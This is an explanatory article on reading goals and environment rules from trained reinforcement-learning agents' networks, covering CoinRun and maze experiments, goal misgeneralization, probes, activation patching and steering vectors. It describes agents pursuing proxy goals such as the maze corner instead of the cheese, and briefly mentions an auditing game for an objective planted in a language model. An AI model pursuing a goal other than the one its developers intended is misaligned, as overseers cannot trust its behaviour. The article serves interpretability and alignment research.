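# Reading goals and environment rules from the internals of trained reinforcement-learning agents

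## The question: can an agent's goal be read from its network?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, often a video game or a simulated robot, and the environment returns a score for how well the agent is doing. Training adjusts the agent over many attempts to increase its total score. The agent is now nearly always a neural network, so training produces a file of thousands or millions of numbers. Something in those numbers, not written by any programmer, makes the agent head for one thing rather than another.

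In a small body of work since 2020, researchers have trained agents in simple environments of their own design, then searched the agents' networks for the goal the agent pursues or the rules of its environment. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asks whether models learn internal representations of goals and whether we can identify them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the observation that the field still has no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

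How hard it is to read an agent's goal from its network depends largely on what the researchers already know. Someone who built the maze and chose the prize has a good idea of what to look for. It is much less clear that someone unfamiliar with the environment could work out the agent's goal from the same network.

### An agent in a maze

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning describes it as a loop. At every step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent gets a reward. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 game-like environments for training and testing agents. In one of these games, for example, a mouse is in a maze with a piece of cheese. The observation is a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the action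 is one of 15 that all the games share, and the reward comes when the mouse reaches the cheese.

The agent chooses actions with its policy network, which takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action. Most training methods also need a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward is still to come. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, the immediate measure of performance, from value, the long-run measure. A mouse two steps from the cheese has received no reward yet, but its value estimate should already be high.

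Cobbe and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between letting the current policy play and updating it. Each update makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than the value estimate predicted, and less probable if it led to less. To keep one round of play from changing the policy too much, PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

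The reward therefore affects the network only during training, by changing how likely it is to take each action. After training, the mouse can run the maze without any reward. Whatever the network retains of "cheese is good" must be inferable from how it turns pictures into moves.

### Three things called the goal

OpenAI's introduction describes the agent's goal as maximizing its cumulative reward. In this sense, the goal is the **training reward**, the score the environment gave the agent during training. In the maze, a line of code gives this reward when the agent gets the cheese.

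*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses "goal" differently, to mean a place to get to. It studies agents that receive a destination as an extra input alongside the observation. This kind of goal is the **target**, the square or object that the agent must reach to succeed in a particular level. The mouse's target is the cheese's location, which changes from maze to maze while the training reward stays the same.

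The **pursued goal** is what the trained policy steers towards across levels. It needs its own name because it can differ from both what training rewarded and the target in a given level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the mouse in mazes where the cheese always lay in the upper-right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The mouse still ran to the corner, although its training reward had been for cheese and its target was now elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the "intended objective" from the "behavioral objective". They call the failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new levels but pursues something other than the intended goal.

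So locating the target inside a network is not enough to identify the goal the agent pursues. The network may accurately represent the cheese's location even as the mouse walks past it. The pursued goal also need not match the training reward in every detail. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), maze agents gained 1 for reaching the right object and lost 0.1 on every other step. "It goes for the red cross" may describe such an agent well, but nobody could reconstruct the step penalty from that description.

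An **environment rule** is a fact about how the environment responds to actions. In Brown and Young's maze, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. That rule would hold even if the prize were elsewhere or there were no prize. The standard formal description of an environment, which OpenAI's introduction also gives, has one function for rewards and a separate one for how states follow from actions. The training reward belongs to the first function and environment rules to the second. The pursued goal is in neither, because it is a property of the policy. Finding a rule inside a network is not straightforward, because a mouse that never bumps into walls may have learned which moves go with which pictures without keeping any general record of what walls do.

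### What there is to read

Weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. The maze network in which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found and moved the target, described in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), has about 3.5 million of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes for one input, so they change when the cheese moves. In a convolutional network, which processes pictures by sliding small filters over them, the activations form channels, which are grids whose positions correspond to positions in the picture. About halfway through the maze network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers for each picture of a maze.

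Analysts have three main tools for interpreting these numbers. One is a **probe**, a small classifier that learns to predict a known quantity from activations. To build one, an analyst could run the network on a few thousand mazes, record the cheese's column in each, and fit the probe to predict it.

An **intervention** is a change made to activations or weights to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. If one channel seems to track the cheese's position, the analyst can raise a single activation in it and check whether the mouse heads for the corresponding square.

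A **sparse autoencoder** represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a meaning. One feature might be active only when the cheese is to the right of the mouse. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the aim as h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, D is a learned dictionary of directions, and z is a list of feature strengths that are nearly all zero. The usual training objective adds the error in reconstructing h to a penalty on the total size of z, and a weighting factor sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features.

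The tools differ in how much the analyst must know beforehand. Training a probe requires labels, so the analyst must already know what to look for, such as the column the cheese is in. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but someone still has to examine what activates each feature and name it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering which features exist, and linear probes when the concept of interest is already chosen.

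### Why decoding a quantity does not show that the network uses it

If a probe correctly identifies the cheese's column in 99 out of 100 mazes, the activations contain that information, at least for mazes of that sort. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the information affects the mouse's next move, and Barez and colleagues list several ways that inference can go wrong.

The probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the cheese. If it was trained only on mazes with the cheese in the upper-right corner, it could find the corner instead and never be wrong on those mazes. The cheese's location may also be present in the network but unused, since early layers pass the image along and later layers may ignore that part of it. A sufficiently flexible probe can even find patterns in noise. The standard check for this last problem is a control task, in which the analyst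 trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. A control task doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies a language model that navigates a grid towards a goal state. Probes recovered a coarse map from the model's activations, with approximate cues to the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's actions broadly agreed with that map. However, the encoding was non-linear. Barez and colleagues advise the most caution in this case, because a complex probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. The agreement between map and actions is encouraging, but both could result from something the probe did not measure.

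Sakib and colleagues trained maze agents from the start on descriptions of the destination made of exact shortest-path distances from a set of landmarks, corrupted to varying degrees. The strongest corruption of far-away distances reversed the order of distant goals in the description. In one large maze, this lowered success by only 6.4 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Because the agents learned from the corrupted descriptions, the result concerns what learning needs, not what a finished network ignores. Still, an analyst who decoded those distances from such an agent would be wrong to assume that its success depended on them.

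Interventions address the problem directly. In amnesic probing, the analyst takes the direction w along which a probe reads the cheese's position and removes that component from the activations:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The rest of the network then runs on h′. If the mouse now gets lost, the removed information probably mattered, unless the cut also damaged something else. If the mouse runs as before, the test is inconclusive, because the network may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere. Activation patching inserts information instead of removing it. The analyst records the cheese component in a maze with the cheese on the left and pastes it into a run with the cheese on the right. If the mouse then turns left, it is using that component.

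### Why generated levels make a test

In Procgen, a program generates every level from a random seed, including the layout, how things look, and where and when they appear. Cobbe and colleagues wanted this variety because agents that always see the same levels can do well by memorizing them. When they trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, most became competent at the first several, but a test on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. There is little point in looking for a goal in an agent that has memorized a route.

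Another benefit is that the experimenter sets the training reward, the target in each level and the environment rules, and so can check whether an analyst has read them correctly from the network. But nobody sets the goal the agent pursues, so the experimenter has to establish it from what the agent does in levels chosen to reveal it.

The choice of levels matters because different explanations of an agent's behaviour can predict the same path in a particular maze. If the cheese is in the upper-right corner, "it goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the corner" predict the same path. If the cheese is in the middle, they predict different paths. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels like the second, in which the true goal and a stand-in for it call for different behaviour.

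Brown and Young did this on a large scale. They trained each agent to reach an object with a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. In the training mazes, an agent that likes red behaves the same as one that likes crosses. Brown and Young then placed two objects in each test maze, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects with 100 attempts per pair, and counted how often the agent reached each object first. Shape tended to influence the choice more than colour. The choices were also fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting. These scores are a reasonable reference for a pursued goal, but they cover only the features that the tests varied. They would not show, for instance, whether the agents also cared how close an object was to the edge.

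### What the analyst already knows

An **informed analyst** knows the environment and the training reward before examining the network. A **blind analyst** has only the network and the format of its inputs and outputs. Most real cases fall between the two, and the work that remains depends heavily on how much the analyst already knows.

| What the analyst has | What is left to find in the maze |
|---|---|
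| The environment and the training reward (informed) | Where the network keeps the cheese's position, whether the moves depend on it, and whether the mouse pursues cheese at all |
| The environment, but not the reward | Which of the things in the maze the mouse is after |
| A list of candidate answers | Which entry fits |
| The meaning of the inputs | That the pictures show a maze game, and what counts as success in it |
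| Only the interface (blind) | All of this, and also that the input numbers form a picture |

These kinds of knowledge can combine. A list of candidates helps more than it seems to, because the analyst only has to pick the right answer instead of finding it from scratch. It also sets a minimum expected score, since a blind guess among twelve possible objects is right one time in twelve. Knowing what the inputs mean also helps a lot, because it lets an analyst make controlled changes, such as moving the cheese in a maze.

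Every result since 2020 falls somewhere on this scale, and its position determines what it is evidence for. When an analyst who already knows about the cheese finds it in the activations, this shows that the activations contain information about the cheese. Showing that the network alone is enough to find it requires an analyst who did not know about the cheese beforehand.

Blinded tests exist for language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which several teams found an objective that another team had planted in a model, but the team without access to the training data failed to find it.

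## 2019–2022: agents trained on generated levels, and goals that differ from the reward

The early part of this work used agents trained on Procgen and on CoinRun, the game that became Procgen's first entry. The seeds vary some features of these games and leave others fixed, which limits what anyone could find in the agents' networks.

### What a seed changes

The seed controls the look of a level and other features that vary by game, which Cobbe and colleagues list for all 16 games. In CoinRun, a platform game, a character starts at the left end of a level and must run and jump to a coin at the right end. The seed determines the platforms, crates and obstacles, which include saws, pacing enemies and chasms. In Maze, the game with the mouse, the seed determines the walls and the size of the maze, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. In Heist, the player must steal a gem from behind coloured locks,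 and the seed determines where the locks and their keys are placed.

The rules are the same for every seed. In every CoinRun level, touching a saw is fatal and the coin is at the far right. So an agent has to recognize saws wherever they appear, but it never needs to tell the coin apart from the end of the level.

Cobbe and colleagues studied the effect of the number of training levels by training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and testing them on new ones. With small sets, agents in almost every game did much better on the levels they had trained on, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, a larger set also raised the score on the training levels, even though more training data is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the mix of levels in a large set works as a curriculum.

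### The objects a CoinRun network detects

In 2020 Jacob Hilton of OpenAI and four colleagues trained a deliberately simple network, with five convolutional layers, on CoinRun and tried to work out what it had learned. They used the game's original version, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced. After about two billion steps of play, the agent failed only about 1 level in 200.

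Hilton's team focused on the value estimate. Since the coin is the only reward in CoinRun, this estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, slightly discounted for time. They wanted to know which things in the picture raised or lowered it.

They began with a method called integrated gradients, which divides an output among the activations that contributed to it. Let A(x) be the activations of the third convolutional layer for picture x, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the value estimate. The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual values, measures at each stage how sensitive the value estimate is to each activation, and multiplies the average sensitivity by the activation:

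attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The attributions add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), the value estimate minus what it would be if all activations were zero. A positive attribution raises the value estimate and a negative one lowers it.

The layer has 32 channels, too many to follow at once. The team therefore collected attributions from a few thousand frames of play and compressed them with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern closely matched a single channel. The team looked at the patches of game pictures that activated each pattern most and labelled it by hand, for example as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left". They had also tried generating pictures to activate a channel as strongly as possible, but this produced only featureless clouds of colour.

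The labels usually made sense, marking coins as good and enemies as bad. Sometimes the sign was wrong, and the team's best guess was that this happened because some objects appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The result would be much the same, so the attribution alone is a poor guide to how much the coin matters.

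To find errors, the team searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had predicted. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background beside a wall as a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching character as a saw. The team called these errors hallucinations. They were too brief to affect the agent's actions, but the first error suggests that the coin feature responds to a yellowish curve beside a wall, which is nearly always a coin in a normal level.

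Finally, the team edited the weights to blind the agent to particular hazards. For saws, they removed the corresponding direction in activation space with the same subtraction as in amnesic probing, and made the change permanent by building the subtraction into the next layer's weights. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause.

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
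|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with saws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made deaths by saw about 34 times as common and left other causes of death almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the agent used the feature to avoid saws. The edited network must still have had some other way of detecting saws, because it failed far less often with visible saws than the original network did with invisible ones.

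Both edits concerned hazards. A matching test for the goal would have removed the coin feature and checked whether the agent still ran to the end of the level. The team also knew the game thoroughly before they examined the network, and every label came from someone who could recognize the game's objects, such as saws.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton's team found readable features almost only in the third layer. That layer deals with objects and their positions, which CoinRun's seeds vary. The earlier layers deal with small visual patterns and the later ones with combinations of objects, but CoinRun has only a handful of patterns and a few simple rules. The team therefore proposed the **diversity hypothesis**: a network will usually develop readable features for one kind of thing, such as objects, if and only if that kind of thing varies enough during training.

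The argument for "only if" is that without variety, a network can memorize, and training doesn't favor features that work in general. The argument for "if" is weaker because a feature must also be useful for the task. The team offered that half as a tendency. If the hypothesis is right, a goal or environment rule that is the same in every level should be among the hardest things to read from a network.

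To test it, the team trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many features in each network were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
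| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements are noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, because a network that has memorized its levels gives a smoothly rising value estimate. They stopped once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven", and one of their experiments went against a simple version of it. When they retrained the network with randomly generated graphics, generating pictures from scratch still didn't work.

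Later evidence is indirect. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found that very small networks store individual data points when trained on little data and general features when trained on a lot. This fits the "only if" half of the hypothesis, but the networks were toy models, not agents. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found that networks that predict CoinRun's reward had low test error but did not adequately represent the relevant features. These networks were not agents either, and Filan did not present the work as a test of the hypothesis, but the result suggests that varied layouts are not enough to guarantee readable features.

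### Moving the coin

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent trying to get the coin behaves the same as one trying to reach the end. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels, then put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

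Counting how often the agent gets the coin can make this look better than it is, because a character that runs through the level will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study named after the game, reports that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Even when the coin is in its usual place, an agent can often reach it without seeing the level. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked out to see what score was trivially achievable, and it scored about 5 out of 10 on CoinRun, which means it got the coin in about half the levels.

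Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably, and doing so in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the original result. They also found that an agent could learn to go for coins anywhere in a level even if the coin had only been in the rightmost 20% of the level during training.

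### A value estimate that disagrees with the policy

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate on 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

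Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall by making the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, so a policy that agreed with it would have stopped there or come back. Neither the policy nor the value estimate was directed at the coin. The policy moved the agent right and the value estimate favoured the wall, even though the two shared most of their network and were trained together.

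This is a serious problem for reading goals from a value estimate, which Hilton's team mainly analyzed, because even a perfect account of this agent's value estimate would have given the wrong answer about the goal it pursued. The two studies used different networks and different versions of the game, so this agent's indifference to coins doesn't contradict the coin feature Hilton's team found. But a coin feature in one CoinRun agent is no reason to expect another agent's value estimate to depend on the coin.

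### Yellow gems and useless keys

Colour, like position, can take the place of the intended goal. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to pass the line to get to the gem. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, since the training reward fits both. Brown and Young's later agents tended to favour shape over colour, so it isn't safe to assume that an agent will follow colour.

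Keys and Chests, a modified version of Heist, rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

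Langosco and colleagues needed a way to distinguish such cases from plain incompetence, so they compared two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal R, and the other is that it is a "device", a fixed table of reactions d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or device. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low in the new levels and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's former location were goal-directed, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The researchers constructed these paths instead of taking them from trained agents, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

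### Preventing the failure through the choice of levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied how many distinguishing levels training needs. Ordinary training maximizes average reward. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing and each level gives a reward of at most 1. An agent that ignores the cheese then loses at most α on average, so training that only gets within ε of the best average can settle on such an agent whenever α ≤ ε.

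Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible return V in a level θ and what the policy π achieves there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret comes within ε of the best average return on any mix of the levels available to the adversary.

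Practical methods only approximate this ideal. In grid-world versions of the corner maze and Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In a third environment, with cheese and a dish, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%, and the strongest succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. But that method used the exact best possible return for each level, which is rarely known in practice. When it had to estimate that return from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare distinguishing levels.

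### Fifteen maze networks, one setting apart

For the corner maze, Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, varying how far from the top-right corner the cheese could be. Mini and colleagues describe the training. Network n trained with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right n by n region of the maze, for n from 1 to 15. For n = 1 the cheese was always in the corner, and for n = 15 the region covered 36% of the 25 by 25 grid. Everything else was the same, including the network design, the reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, and the 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels.

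Such a set is useful because the experimenter knows exactly how the networks' training differed. The experimenter could give an analyst the unlabeled networks and ask for each one's value of n, which a random guess would get right one time in 15. But a correct answer would not fully describe the goal a network pursues. Langosco and colleagues found that widening the region made agents better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but the agents still used location as a stand-in until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues report that networks 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In the other 13, the agent was less likely to go to the cheese the further it was from the top-right corner.

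That effect did not weaken steadily as n grew. In a statistical model of each network's choices, the coefficient for distance from the corner was −1.94 for n = 3, −1.21 for n = 11 and −2.29 for n = 13. Each figure comes from one network and only about 550 mazes, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, knowing the exact training region is not enough to predict how the agent will weigh the cheese against the corner.

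These experiments showed that studying what an agent's network detects, a reasonable approach until then, is not enough to find its goal. Hilton's team could list the objects a network detected and say which were favorable to the agent. Such a list could be very accurate even for an agent that handles every obstacle and then runs past the coin. Mini and colleagues set out to study goals specifically, and chose network 5 partly because it misgeneralizes, sometimes going to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Inside it, they found channels that track the cheese's location.

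## 2023: finding and moving the target inside a maze-solving network

By the end of training, network 5 almost always reached the cheese when it was in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. To find out when the mouse goes to cheese placed elsewhere, Mini and colleagues first looked for a pattern in its choices. They then searched the network for a representation of the cheese's location and tried to redirect the mouse by changing it.

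### When the mouse goes to the cheese

The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to the cheese and only one to the top-right corner. The two routes begin together, and the square where they separate is the **decision square**. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the mouse's path doesn't show whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner.

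Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, which is the accuracy of always guessing that it would. To improve on that, they used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. They tried 11 features, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner, measured both in steps along the maze and in a straight line.

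Many of these distances rise and fall together, since a long walk usually also covers a long straight line. This makes the weights in a regression unreliable, and even their signs can be wrong. The team therefore kept only the features that helped on their own and whose weights had the same sign in all of 2,000 random splits of the data. Three passed:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
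- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse is less likely to go to the cheese when any of these three factors is larger. Together they predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes not used for fitting, so the error rate fell from 28.6% to 17.6%. Most of the gain comes from the cheese's distance to the corner. Dropping that factor lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others left it at nearly 82%.

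The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most surprising of the three, because an agent that simply wants its reward soon should care how far it has to walk. Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin, because leaving out this distance did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 mazes. The evidence for walking distance is better. When the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese.

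Some features of the maze predict the mouse's choice at each decision square, so the choice is clearly not random. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues, but this is an interpretation. A single goal could produce a similar pattern if it assigned some value to the cheese and some to being near the corner, and gave less weight to later rewards. The team doubted that such a formula would predict the mouse's choices well, but they did not test one.

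Mini and colleagues had reasons beyond the regression. A commenter on the forum version of the study pointed out that going to the corner would not have been enough to earn the reward in training, since the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 by 5 region. Going to the corner was the same as going to the cheese for network 1, but network 5 had to do more than reach the corner and was still drawn to it. In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither place. In one, it settles in a dead end well below the top-right corner. The researchers at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, then decided that the agent's goals were more complex than reaching the cheese and the corner.

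The team had expected several goals because they were working from shard theory. *Exploring shard like behavior* (2024) says the theory models reinforcement-learning agents as collections of "contextually activated decision influences", or shards, and that what a shard is mechanistically is still an open question.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The search inside the network began when Alex Turner, who supervised the project, suggested running the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Peli Grietzer then looked through the channels where the activations differed. In channel 55, about halfway through the network, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere.

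The team built a maze editor that redrew the activations whenever they moved the cheese. They looked through all 128 channels of that layer and judged by eye that 11 followed the cheese around the maze. Someone else might have chosen a different set. When Grietzer set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's tendency to move towards the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change.

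The network's design makes such maps less surprising, because convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring positions. By this layer, a pixel in the top-left corner can have affected at most 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and one in the middle about 100. Any channel that responds to the cheese must therefore respond near it, much as a channel that detects saws in CoinRun responds near saws. It matters more whether later layers use these maps to choose the mouse's moves.

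### Swapping activations between mazes

Mini and colleagues tested this with resampling, a form of activation patching. They ran the network on one maze and replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a second maze.

Suppose the cheese is on the left in the first maze. If the 11 channels matter only for the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the second maze has different walls but cheese in the same place. If the second maze has its cheese on the right, the mouse should act as though the cheese were on the right.

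Across 200 mazes, the team checked whether the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square. It did in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The gap is good evidence that the channels affect the mouse largely through the cheese's location. If that were their only effect, the second figure would be zero, so the channels must also carry other information that affects the mouse's choice, such as where nearby walls are.

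The 40% should not be compared with 100%, because a mouse that was going to ignore the cheese anyway has no reason to change its move when the cheese seems to be elsewhere. When the team pasted in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse often went to the corner, as it often does when real cheese is that far away from it.

A second measurement gave a weaker result. For 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in the action probabilities over every square the mouse could stand on:

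| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the cheese's location matters only when the cheese-tracking channels are swapped. But swapping these channels had more effect than swapping random ones even when the cheese was in the same place, which the hypothesis does not predict. Mini and colleagues suggest that by choosing channels that visibly respond to the cheese, they may also have chosen channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse in general. They also note that the average combines the few squares where the mouse has a real choice with the many where it does not. The count at decision squares is the more relevant test, but the second table is a reason not to describe the 11 channels as only recording where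 the cheese is.

### Steering the mouse with one activation

If channel 55 affects the mouse by marking the cheese's location, then marking a different location should send the mouse there. The team chose a square in the maze, found the corresponding position in the channel's 16 by 16 grid, and set that one activation to +5.5, about nine times the normal value at the cheese (around 0.6). They had tuned this value by hand on one maze.

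The mouse often went to the marked part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, even though the edit changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The upper right was the easiest place to send the mouse, and the edit could not send it to some squares.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues used the **normalized path probability**, which is roughly the probability per step that the mouse stays on the direct route to a square. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₜ be the squares on the shortest path from the start to the chosen square, and let aᵢ be the move that leads from sᵢ to the next square. Then for a policy π:

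P(sₜ | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

For example, suppose a square is three steps away and the policy gives the three correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product, 0.216, is the chance that the mouse goes directly there. The normalized path probability is the cube root of that product, 0.6. A ten-step path with a probability of 0.6 at every step also scores 0.6, so the measure doesn't penalize a square just for being far away.

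The team removed the cheese, targeted each open square of the maze in turn, and averaged the scores. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

These averages are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If the probability were 0.647 at each of ten steps, the mouse would walk straight to the square only about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. The advantage of editing all 11 channels is therefore larger than the two averages suggest, at least for distant squares. The mouse could also reach the square after a detour, which the measure doesn't count.

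Success depended on where the target was. When the team edited the seven channels it considered most effective, the score was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top-right corner and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from that route. The score was still higher than in the unedited network at every distance, so the mark attracted the mouse everywhere, but the edit did not remove the competing pull towards the corner.

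Finally, the team put real cheese on each square instead of editing activations. This drew the mouse more strongly than any of their edits. They conclude that the network also seeks cheese through mechanisms outside the 11 channels. Part of the gap could also arise because the edits were crude, since a single oversized activation differs from the pattern that real cheese produces across a channel.

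### Adding and subtracting vectors

The subtraction that first led Grietzer to channel 55 was also a way to control the mouse. Let A(m, c, p) be all 32,768 activations of the layer when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at p, and let p₀ be the starting square. The **cheese vector** is the difference that cheese makes at the start:

v_cheese = A(m, c, p₀) − A(m, no cheese, p₀)

To use it, the team added a multiple of it to the activations wherever the mouse was in the maze:

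A′(m, c, p) = A(m, c, p) + α v_cheese

Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector, which gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese when the mouse is at the starting square. The result may not match if the mouse is elsewhere, because the vector was computed with the mouse at the starting square.

Subtracting the cheese vector still lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes, and the mouse mostly went towards the top right instead. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disturb the network.

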